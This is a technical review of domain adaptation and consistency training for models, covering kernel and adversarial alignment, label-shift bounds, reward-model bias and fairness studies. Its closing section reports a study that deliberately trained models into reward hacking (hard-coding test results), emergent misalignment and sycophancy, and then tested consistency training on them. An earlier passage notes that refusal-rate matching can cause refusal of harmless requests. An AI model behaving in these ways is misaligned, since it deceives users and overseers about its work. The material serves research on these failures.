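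Suppose every source input has the representation 0, every target input has the representation 1, and the kernel is $e^{-(z - z')^2/2}$. Similarity is 1 within each domain and 0.61 across domains, so the squared distance is 1 + 1 − 1.21 = 0.79. If training moves half the source inputs to 1, the squared distance falls to 0.20.

Long and colleagues compute this distance at each of the last three layers of an image network, where features depend most on the dataset, and add it to the ordinary label loss. They use a weighted mixture of kernels because different kernels detect different properties of a distribution. Comparing every input with every other would be slow, so they divide the inputs into groups of two source and two target examples and compare only within each group.

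Ganin and colleagues compared the two methods on photographs of 31 types of office object, taken from Amazon's website, a digital SLR camera and a webcam:

| Target accuracy (%) | Source only | Kernel | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon → webcam | 64.2 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| SLR → webcam | 96.1 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Webcam → SLR | 97.8 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

Adversarial training did better on the one hard task. On the other two there was little left to gain.

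### When the classes are not equally common

Both methods can cause errors if the two domains contain different proportions of each class. Suppose a disease affects 50% of patients at the source hospital and 10% at the target hospital. If the representations of the notes have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier will predict the disease equally often at both.

Call that shared rate $r$, and let $b$ be the true rate at one of the hospitals. The difference between $r$ and $b$ equals the share of patients who are false positives minus the share who are false negatives. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least $|r - b|$. Adding the two hospitals gives

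$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge |r - 0.5| + |r - 0.1| \ge 0.4$$

If the classifier makes no errors at the source hospital, it must misdiagnose at least 40% of patients at the target hospital. A classifier that labeled every patient there healthy would be wrong about only 10%. Statistical parity also forces errors when the true rates of two groups differ.

This problem could also arise with language models. Suppose half of the prompts in a safety test are harmful, but only 10% of real users' prompts are. Training the model to refuse equally often in both settings would make it refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones, or both. Matching the refusal rate on two versions of the same request avoids this, because both versions are equally harmful.

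Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. They measure distance by $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence with logarithms to base 2. Let $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ be the distributions of true labels in the two domains and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ the distributions of representations. If the labels are at least as far apart as the representations, then

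$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \frac{1}{2}\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S, Z_T)\big)^2$$

The proof uses three facts. First, the predictions in the two domains are no further apart than the representations they are computed from. Second, the distance between the two domains' true labels is at most the sum of three distances: between the true labels and the predictions in the first domain, between the two domains' predictions, and between the predictions and the true labels in the second domain. Third, the distance between the true labels and the predictions within each domain is at most the square root of the error rate.

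For base rates of 50% and 10% and perfect alignment, this bound is about 7%, far below the 40% from the simpler argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. With two classes, the simpler argument also extends to imperfect alignment. The predicted rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between the representations, so the total error is at least 40% minus that distance.

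*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. That conclusion seems too strong for small differences. With base rates of 50% and 45%, the unavoidable total error is 5%, which may be acceptable if adaptation removes more error than that.

One remedy is to reweight the source examples. In the hospital example, giving each source patient with the disease a weight of 0.2 and each healthy one a weight of 1.8 lowers the source base rate to 10%. But the developer needs to know the target base rate to choose those weights, and has no target labels from which to estimate it. Zhao and colleagues leave open when one can align the label distributions without target labels.

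### Whether this happens in practice

Zhao and colleagues ran domain-adversarial training on three sets of digit images with different label distributions. On four source-target pairs, target accuracy rose in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. They take this as support for the theory.

Some of the decline may instead come from ordinary overfitting to the source domain, which adversarial training can reduce. Ganin and colleagues had seen a slight decline of the same kind on the office photographs, and it was much worse when they switched off the domain classifier.

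*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) reports a cleaner experiment. The source domain was a standard set of handwritten digits, and the target domain was the same set with some digits removed, so a network trained only on the source should have done well. Adversarially trained networks did steadily worse as more digits were removed. When the target images also had photographic backgrounds, adversarial training helped at first, but with enough digits missing it did no better than training on the source alone.

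Johansson and colleagues then kept each adversarially trained representation fixed and refitted only the final predictor, using target labels. The refitted predictors did almost as well as networks trained entirely on target labels. The representations still contained the information needed to recognise the digits, but a predictor trained on the source domain mapped them to the wrong digits.

### Matching the wrong classes

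Even when base rates are equal, alignment can match source examples of one class with target examples of another. *DIRL* (2020), a paper on transferring robot skills from simulation to the real world, calls this "cross label matching". Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input.

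| Input | Domain | Correct label | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | Source | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| −0.5 to 0 | Source | 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | Target | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | Target | 0 | 0.5 to 1 |

Before the shift, a simple rule that labels inputs 1 if they lie between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 otherwise, classifies everything correctly. After the shift, the two domains have exactly the same distribution of representations, but each representation has opposite correct labels in the two domains. Any classifier that uses these representations is right in one domain wherever it is wrong in the other, so its two error rates sum to 100%, and a classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

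Ben-David and colleagues' bound still holds here, but it is useless because the shift that reduced the distance between the domains to zero also raised $\lambda^*$ from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound doesn't reveal the problem either. It is zero because half of the labels are 1 in both domains. The individual changes cancel in the average, just as they do when a cue changes a model's answer to every question without changing its average rate.

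Johansson and colleagues show that the training objective may not distinguish a representation that works in the target domain from one that fails completely there. In their example, each input has two features, and the correct label is 1 when the second feature is positive. The two features always have opposite signs in the source domain and the same sign in the target domain. A representation that keeps only one feature has the same distribution in both domains, whichever feature it keeps. It also allows perfect predictions in the source domain, because the sign of each feature determines the sign of the other. Keeping either feature therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, but keeping the second gives no target errors, while keeping the first makes every target prediction wrong.

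The failing representation has lost information that was redundant in the source domain but essential in the target domain. Johansson and colleagues derive a new bound that includes this loss as a separate term, which nobody can observe without target labels. The term is zero if one can recover the input from its representation, so they suggest training the network to reconstruct its inputs. This limits the loss of information but also works against alignment, because a perfectly reversible representation cannot increase the overlap between the two domains.

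They also argue that the two domains' distributions often don't need to match inside the model. If the source domain contains every kind of input found in the target domain, a developer can instead weight each source example by how much more common it is in the target domain, then train on the weighted examples. Inputs that are much rarer in the source domain than in the target get very large weights, which makes the estimates noisy.

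*Learning Overlapping Representations for the Estimation of Individualized Treatment Effects* (Zhang, Bellot and van der Schaar, 2020) makes the same argument about estimating the effects of policies. Motivated unemployed people are more likely to join a training programme and also more likely to find a job. Removing motivation from the representation would make participants and non-participants look alike, but would also remove one of the best predictors of who finds work.

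### Making pairs inside each domain

An instance-level method can avoid these failures by creating pairs artificially. The developer takes an unlabelled input, changes it in a way that should not affect its class, and trains the model to give the same prediction for both versions. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, do this with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim q(x' \mid x)}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y \mid x')\big)$$

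where $q$ produces altered versions of $x$, and $\tilde\theta$ is a copy of the current parameters that the gradient does not pass through. For text, they translate a passage into another language and back. With 20 labelled film reviews and many unlabelled ones, their model misjudged the sentiment of 4.2% of test reviews, slightly better than the previous best model, which had used 25,000 labels. Consistency training for language models such as BCT descends from this idea, with a cue in place of the translation.

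Differences in base rates do no harm when training on pairs, because both members of a pair come from the same patient or review and so have the same correct label. If 10% of a hospital's patients have a disease, 10% have it on each side of its pairs, and the loss does not push the model's predicted rate towards the 50% of another hospital. It also does not push the model to treat an ill patient at one hospital like a healthy patient at another.

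The weakness is that the pairs cover only changes that somebody knows how to make. Translating a clinical note into French and back might change its phrasing, but it will not reproduce another hospital's template. Feder and colleagues describe three ways to produce more specific pairs. People can edit texts by hand, which is accurate but expensive. Programs can swap words from a list, but they miss any word that is not on it. A language model can rewrite the whole text, but it may change more than intended.

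Sometimes it isn't clear what the right pair would be. Feder and colleagues give the example of converting American English to British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but whether "Congress" should become "Parliament" depends on whether the writer's country is supposed to affect the content of the text or only its spelling. Turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping everything else the same is harder still. Edited pairs can also introduce new shortcuts. People asked to rewrite sentences without negation may all use some other pattern that predicts the label.

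Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, look for pairs in the existing data. They assume that each input comes from an underlying object, such as a particular handwritten digit, and that the domain changes only how that object appears, for example by rotating it. Two inputs from the same object should therefore have the same representation. When nobody has recorded which inputs share an object, their algorithm starts by pairing random inputs of the same class from different domains. It trains a representation that brings each pair together, re-pairs the inputs whose representations are now closest, and repeats.

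This method needs labels in every training domain, but pairing examples only within a class prevents one class from being matched to another. Mahajan and colleagues also argue that matching the distribution of each class would not be enough. A representation could match mild cases at one hospital with severe cases at another while the distributions for the class as a whole still matched. Such a representation must depend on something besides the illness, so it may fail at a third hospital.

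### What the benchmarks found

Broad comparisons from this period were disappointing for nearly every specialised method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image benchmarks on which a model trains on several labelled domains and is tested on a new one. When all methods, including adversarial training and kernel matching, were tuned with equal care, none beat ordinary training on the pooled data by more than one percentage point on average.

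DomainBed gives the model no data from the new domain, which puts adaptation methods at a disadvantage. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) removed this disadvantage by adding unlabelled data to eight datasets with realistic shifts, such as tissue images from different hospitals. Methods using these data, including domain-adversarial training and methods that rely on augmentation, still had limited success.

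The benchmarks therefore suggest that neither training on pairs nor matching distributions helps much unless its assumptions fit the shift. They do not show that training on pairs is reliably better. They are also several years old and tested far smaller models than today's, so they provide little evidence about how large language models would respond to the same training.

### Whether a statistical test can replace pairs

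A developer without true pairs might still test for conditions that every pairwise-invariant model must satisfy. Veitch and colleagues derived such conditions in a 2021 paper on counterfactual invariance, which Feder and colleagues summarise. Let $f(X)$ be the prediction for a text $X$, $Z$ the feature that the model should ignore, and $Y$ the correct label. Counterfactual invariance means that $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all $z$ and $z'$, where $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$.

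The condition depends on what causes what. A diagnosis influences what the doctor writes, so in the hospital example the label is a cause of the text. An invariant prediction must then be independent of the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis:

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

In content moderation, the text causes the label, because moderators read a comment before judging it. The prediction must then be independent of the feature overall, $f(X) \perp Z$. For yes-or-no predictions, this condition is statistical parity and the earlier one is equalised odds, with the writing style or hospital in place of a protected group.

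Choosing the wrong condition can rule out accurate classifiers. In the hospital example, requiring $f(X) \perp Z$ would again force the two error rates to sum to at least 40%, while equalised odds would still allow a perfect classifier.

To train on a condition, the developer adds a penalty for violating it, often a kernel measure of dependence. This requires a record of $Z$ for each training example but no pairs. Feder and colleagues report that such penalties make models more invariant in practice and improve their accuracy on new distributions. They also point out that invariance implies independence, but not the reverse.

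Fawkes and Evans show how little independence guarantees. Suppose a classifier reads 100 notes, and each note could have been written in style A or style B. There are only four ways the prediction for a note can depend on its style: it can be positive in both, negative in both, positive only in A or positive only in B. Here are three classifiers, with the number of notes of each type:

| | Positive in both | Negative in both | Positive only in A | Positive only in B | Predictions unaffected by style |
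|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Classifier 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Classifier 3 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

If a coin toss decides the style of each note, all three classifiers predict positive for half of the notes in each style, so their predictions are statistically independent of style. Yet changing a note's style has no effect on classifier 1's predictions and reverses all of classifier 3's. As with the choice of coupling, more data would not help tell the classifiers apart, because each note exists in only one style.

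Fawkes and Evans generalize this example by proving that no set of independence conditions, however many variables it covers, limits how often changing $Z$ would change the outcome. They also show that a model picked at random from the causal models with discrete variables that satisfy the conditions has probability zero of being exactly invariant. This second result is less worrying than it sounds, because training does not pick models at random and a small departure from exact invariance may do no harm.

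Accuracy does limit how often the predictions can differ, however. If a classifier is wrong about at most 10% of the notes in each style, its predictions in the two styles can differ on at most 20% of notes, because at least one of two conflicting predictions must be wrong. The table can show such extreme differences only because its classifiers give positive predictions half the time. Independence therefore guarantees least when the model is inaccurate or when there is no correct answer, as with many requests for advice.

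Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an exactly invariant function can depend only on inputs that $Z$ does not influence. Kusner and colleagues had already pointed out the converse, that a predictor using only such inputs is counterfactually fair. If the hospital influences everything in a note, the only exactly invariant classifier is one that gives every patient the same prediction. In practice, developers therefore have to settle for approximate invariance and need some way to measure it.

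Fawkes and Evans prove that independence can establish the weaker requirement of equal distributions when the test accounts for every variable that affects both $Z$ and the outcome. If a coin toss decides which prompts receive a cue, for example, no such variables exist, and equal rates show that the cue has no average effect. But the cue could still have opposite effects on different prompts that cancel out, and ruling that out for every prompt requires the pairs that the test was supposed to replace.

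## Both targets tested on open-ended answers

When the cue is a phrase in a prompt, pairs are easy to make, but someone still has to decide whether two answers match. This is simple for a multiple-choice letter but much harder for free text. Two answers can give the same advice in different words, or share many words but rest on different assumptions. Demir and colleagues asked one of their trained models to describe the role of a male change management executive, and then a female one. Both answers began with the heading "Strategic change leader". The man's second heading was "Human resource expert" and the woman's was "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion".

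Imran and colleagues had compared the two kinds of target on multiple-choice questions. Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared them on open-ended answers, using pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's stated race or gender.

### Why scores for different prompts share no scale

One way to look past the wording is to score each answer with a reward model and compare the scores. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on their scores $r$ as follows:

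$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding 2 to every score for one prompt changes none of the model's predictions, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that the same holds for any quantity that depends only on the prompt. Training therefore leaves that quantity undetermined, and an answer that scores 7 on one prompt may be no better than one that scores 5 on another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that reward models could also learn from comparisons between answers to different prompts, which would put their scores on a common scale. But Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model that Demir and colleagues used, was trained with the standard objective.

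To see how Skywork reacts to race and gender, they scored identical answers under both versions of each prompt. It gave the higher score under the white version 69% of the time and under the male version 74% of the time. The size of this advantage depended on which prompt the answer was originally a response to:

| Average extra score under the white or male prompt | Answers to the white or male prompt | Answers to the black or female prompt |
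|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Gender | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The average of each row, about 0.24, is a general preference for white and male prompts. It does no harm in GRPO, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Half the difference between the columns, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, is a bonus that answers get under their own prompt. Because GRPO does not cancel this bonus, GRPO rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the group.

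Other reward models have different preferences. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of otherwise identical answers. A reward model they trained on a legal advice forum scored the woman's version higher about 90% of the time.

### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Let $x$ and $x'$ be two versions of a prompt, such as one about a woman and one about a man. Neither is a clean prompt, so there is no reference version. Demir and colleagues used GRPO to raise the Skywork score and tried four ways of connecting the two versions.

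Response Matching, the instance-level method, compares the two prompts token by token. If $q_t$ and $q'_t$ are the next-token distributions under the two prompts, the penalty for answers $y$ of $|y|$ tokens is

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_y\left[\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{JS}}(q_t, q'_t)\right]$$

with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1.

Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts. This requires a rule $\tau$ that rewrites an answer about one person as an answer about the other. The rule swaps a fixed list of words, so "She can call her doctor tomorrow" becomes "He can call his doctor tomorrow", but it leaves quotations and phrases such as "Black Friday" alone. It cannot change names, and it also swaps words that refer to other people, turning "his advice to his son" into "her advice to her daughter". The answer then earns the average score

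$$\frac{1}{2}\big[r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y))\big]$$

An answer that scores well only under its own prompt loses credit, but an answer with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with scores of 5 and 5. The method therefore does not push the two scores together.

Reward Expectation Matching is a distribution-level method. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the mean scores of the answers to $x$ and $x'$. The resulting correction to each answer's reward works like the one in RMCT, with a score in place of a yes-or-no trait, except that both prompts move towards each other. But $\mu$ and $\mu'$ come from different prompts, so a gap between them may reflect only the reward model's arbitrary scale.

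Transformed Reward Expectation Matching removes this problem by comparing scores only under the same prompt. It takes the answers to the male prompt, rewrites them to be about a woman, and scores them under the female prompt alongside the answers that the female prompt actually received. It then does the reverse under the male prompt:

$$\frac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x, \tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x', y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x', \tau(y))]\big)^2$$

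Suppose every answer deserves a 5, but the reward model adds 2 to all scores under the male prompt and 1 to any answer under its own prompt. The mean scores are then:

| | Under the female prompt | Under the male prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the female prompt | 6 | 7 (rewritten) |
| Answers to the male prompt | 5 (rewritten) | 8 |

Reward Expectation Matching compares a mean of 6 with a mean of 8. The gap of 2 comes entirely from the scale, because the bonus for tailoring raises both means equally and doesn't affect the gap. The transformed version compares 6 with 5 and 8 with 7. The extra 2 points cancel in these comparisons, and the gap of 1 left in each is the bonus for tailoring.

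Both methods still constrain only averages. A model could recommend fixed-rate mortgages to women and variable-rate mortgages to men, and both losses would be zero if the reward model scored the two recommendations equally under both prompts.

### How the methods performed

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs from public collections of prompts, 1,636 differing in race (black or white) and 946 in gender (female or male). They first fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never referred to a person. The resulting model treated the groups almost alike but was not very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with each method, and with the Skywork score alone for comparison, using only pairs they judged should receive the same answer.

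Three other language models judged the open-ended answers. Each judge assessed one answer at a time against a hypothetical version of the prompt with the race or gender swapped. It gave 0 to 4 points on each of four criteria: whether the advice would stay the same, whether the answer assumed the same level of ability, whether the tone was neutral, and whether the answer avoided unrequested comments about the person's group. The final score was the median of the judges' scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

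Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but received the lowest judge scores on all four criteria. It also produced the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The four matching methods reached a similar level of helpfulness with less bias, and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching received the highest judge score. Demir and colleagues plot most of these results without tabulating them, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. They also describe how each method tended to fail:

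| Training | Typical failures in open-ended answers |
|---|---|
| Skywork score alone | Stereotypes, changes in advice and tone, comments about the group, claims that look like citations |
| Response Matching | Short phrases about the group in otherwise similar answers, which then drift apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | Whole paragraphs of unrequested comment about the group |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Identity or diversity themes for one group only, changes in advice |
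| Transformed version | Mostly unrequested comments and disclaimers |

Response Matching did well on forced-choice tests but fell well behind on open-ended answers. It produced the two descriptions of the change management executive, which scored 26.6 out of 100, based on the lower of the two answers' average scores. The average divergence between the next-token distributions was only 0.007, compared with a maximum of about 0.69. At that average, a 400-token answer could still include about four complete disagreements, and one is enough to start a section on gender inclusion. Once the answers differ, each continues from its own text, but the penalty only compares predictions that follow the same text.

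This is weak evidence against instance-level training in general. Response Matching was a mild penalty weighed against the Skywork score, and Demir and colleagues did not test BCT. They could have done so for the many pairs whose source prompt did not mention race or gender, using that prompt as the clean one.

The paper shows answers to three pairs of prompts from the model trained on the Skywork score alone and from the transformed version:

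| Request | Skywork score alone | Transformed version |
|---|---|---|
| Help a white or black grandmother find a Medicare plan | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Describe the schooling of a typical male or female chef | 60.9 | 92.2 |
| Set a male or female student a data visualisation task | 85.9 | 100.0 |

The model trained on the Skywork score alone recommended "culturally competent, patient-centered support" for the black grandmother and suggested searching for "Black Medicare navigator near me". The transformed version gave both grandmothers ordinary advice about comparing plans and costs. Three examples are too few to establish an average difference, but they illustrate what the scores mean.

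No method prevented bias from growing. Reward Expectation Matching ended with a DiscrimEval gap much larger than the starting model's. Even after transformed matching, answers to a group's own prompt scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than rewritten answers to the other prompt, although the two sets of scores had been nearly equal before reinforcement learning. Doubling the weight of the matching term reduced the DiscrimEval gap further but lowered both helpfulness and the judge score. Demir and colleagues chose the weight used in the comparison partly because it gave the transformed version its best judge score, which slightly favours that method.

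All these results come from one small model trained with one reward model. A reward model with a weaker bonus for tailoring would presumably cause less bias to begin with, and a larger model might respond differently to the same penalties.

### Whether forced-choice tests can stand in for open answers

On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the model trained on the Skywork score alone looked less biased than the starting model, even though the judges rated its open-ended answers worst. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) found a similar mismatch when it compared simple bias tests with bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises written by seven models. The model that was least biased on the simple tests was also least biased on the writing tasks no more often than chance.

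Forced-choice scores also depend heavily on presentation. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same questions in 22 formats, which differed only in how the options looked and whether the answer came before or after the explanation. On one benchmark, the format typically explained about 90% of the variation in a model's score. So small differences between training methods on such tests mean little unless they persist across formats.

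### Judging two answers side by side

The judges in the Meta study never saw the answer to the other version of the prompt, so they could easily miss a difference that was noticeable only when the two answers were compared. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's models by sending real users' requests to a chatbot under names typical of different groups. They then showed both answers to GPT-4o without revealing which name had received which. GPT-4o had to decide whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round.

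Hiding the names mattered because, when Eloundou and colleagues revealed who had received each answer, GPT-4o called nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the labels. The judges in the Meta study knew the person's race or gender, so they may have been oversensitive in the same way.

The score for a prompt is

$$h = \Pr(\text{stereotype}) - \Pr(\text{reverse stereotype})$$

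The subtraction removes sampling noise, because chance alone produces stereotypes and reverse stereotypes equally often. Effects in opposite directions could still cancel when $h$ is averaged over prompts, but little can have cancelled in GPT-4o mini's answers, because reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as stereotypes.

Across random requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model tested. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o's ratings correlated strongly with people's for gender (0.86) but less well for race, from 0.75 for Asian–White comparisons to 0.34 for Hispanic–White ones.

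Eloundou and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made bias roughly 3 to 12 times smaller, the opposite of what Demir and colleagues found. The models' starting points may explain much of the difference. The Meta model had learned from text with no people in it and had almost no bias to reduce, while OpenAI's models had been fine-tuned in a more ordinary way. OpenAI's reward signals may also have discouraged stereotypes directly. The prompts differed too, since Meta's stated race or gender outright and OpenAI's gave only a name. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) notes that such explicit statements are less common than names in real conversations. Reinforcement learning can evidently increase or reduce demographic bias, depending on what it rewards and the model it starts from.

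### Which pairs should match at all

Some prompts should get different answers for different groups. Demir and colleagues therefore had a language model sort their pairs into three classes, following a policy they developed with experts:

| Class | Pairs | What the answers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same advice in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the person's race or gender | Notable female or male filmmakers |
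| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

They acknowledge that these labels encode contestable value judgments, and for that reason they do not plan to release them as a standard.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) make the argument for the dependent class in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model can score perfectly on such tests by ignoring groups, but it will then be wrong about the US military draft, which applies only to men. They separate descriptive questions, such as who can be drafted, which have factual answers, from normative questions, which depend on values. Whether employers should try harder to recruit Black management analysts is a normative question, so people who reject the benchmark's values can reasonably reject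 its answer.

Their benchmark has 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. Let $A$ be the number of questions in the first half that a model answers correctly, $N$ the total number in that half, and $W$ the number in the second half on which it wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

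A model that gets 600 of 1,000 difference questions right, and wrongly singles out a group on 200 questions where groups should be treated alike, scores 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.75 on the other measure. A model that always treats groups alike has a DiffAware score of zero. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o were close to perfect on older fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure. Prompts telling models to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware further. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to say that neither sex was. Invariance training could cause the same errors if its effect spread to pairs that should get different answers.

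Researchers disagree about why models do badly here. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. Asking a model to decide whether the groups should be treated differently before answering gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 comparisons. But Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency in *DART* when they asked Llama 3 8B only to classify questions. It classified group differences as relevant to 89% of questions, when the correct share was about half. Training on explained examples made its classifications more accurate but its explanations more harmful, so Pan and colleagues added another round of training, which removed most of the harm.

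The agnostic class is the hardest to settle by rule. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), which tests models that process the user's voice, considers tailoring by age or gender appropriate only when the user asks for it. Under that rule, most agnostic pairs would become invariant. Answers might then be less helpful on average, but *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) gives a reason to distrust that average. Demographic profiles improved the average fit with people's values for five of the seven models it tested, but only by making the answers to members of a group more alike.

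Demir and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to match selectively by training on invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts together and applying a matching method only to the invariant pairs. In the judges' results, the matching methods beat training on the Skywork score alone on invariant pairs. On dependent pairs, they kept answers near their original quality, while the Skywork score alone made them worse. On the forced-choice tests, however, the DiscrimEval gap grew as much with matching as without it, and the transformed version answered fewer questions correctly when the groups should be treated differently. Some of the invariance may have spread to pairs that should differ, as it did when Garg and colleagues applied their penalty only to non-toxic comments.

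## Whether consistency makes behaviour better or worse

A model can satisfy any form of invariance and still behave badly. One that gives the same dangerous advice with and without a cue satisfies even the strictest form. Training for either target can therefore make a model worse if the behaviour it copies is worse than the behaviour it replaces.

Suppose a share $s$ of requests contain the cue, and a model misbehaves at rate $p$ without the cue and $q$ with it. If training brings the cued rate to $p$ and leaves the clean rate alone, the overall rate of misbehaviour changes by

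$$p - \big[(1-s)\,p + s\,q\big] = s\,(p - q)$$

If the cue appears in 30% of requests, changing the cued rate to match the clean rate lowers the overall rate by 10.5 percentage points when the clean rate is 5% and the cued rate is 40%, but raises it by 6 points when the clean rate is 80% and the cued rate is 60%.

### Training misbehaving models to be consistent

Africa and Mani studied this risk by making models misbehave on purpose and then training them to be consistent. They fine-tuned seven open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to fail in four ways:

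- Reward hacking: the model learns to cheat on tasks, for example by hard-coding the expected results of a coding test.
- Emergent misalignment: the model trains on subtly reckless financial advice, then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.
- Spurious correlation: the model learns to rate a restaurant review highly whenever it mentions ambiance.
- Sycophancy: the model trains on about 20 maths problems in which it confirms a user's correct answer, then confirms wrong answers too.

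Using five random seeds for each of the five smaller models and one for each of the two largest, they produced 108 misbehaving models. That was the first phase. In the second, a consistency method produced answers to new prompts. In the third, Africa and Mani fine-tuned the model on those answers and measured the misbehaviour again. Five methods work this way:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
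- Diverse decoding generates three answers with different sampling procedures and lets a separate ranking model choose.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format.
- Self-refinement asks the model to improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding asks the model to score its own answer and adds the score to the training text.

None of these five involves a cue. Only the other two methods, BCT and ACT, train on pairs of clean and cued prompts. The table gives the average rate of each misbehaviour before consistency training, the share of runs in which it fell, and the average change in percentage points.

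| | Rate before (%) | Runs with a fall, all methods (%) | Change, five other methods | Change, BCT | Change, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | 63 | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | 72 | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3 | 50 | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | 25 | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, sycophancy mostly rose, and spurious correlation showed no clear trend. BCT and ACT, which each had 20 runs per type of failure, had the largest effects. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of the 20 ACT runs. It fell in 7 of the 20 BCT runs, which is compatible with chance.

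The large improvements from BCT and ACT may partly reflect damage to the models. After BCT, the models averaged 25.7% on MMLU and 1.5% on GPQA, where guessing gives 25% on both. A GPQA score that far below chance suggests that many of the models no longer gave readable answers, which would also make them less able to cheat. ACT's figures were 28.2% and 5.0%. For the other five methods, one of the paper's tables gives an MMLU average of about 52% and another implies about 33%, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

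The rise in sycophancy seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same two methods. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, which usually answered clean prompts well, whereas their own models were already sycophantic and often misbehaved on clean prompts too. This explanation is plausible in general but fits their own example poorly, because the clean prompt there only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion to agree with.

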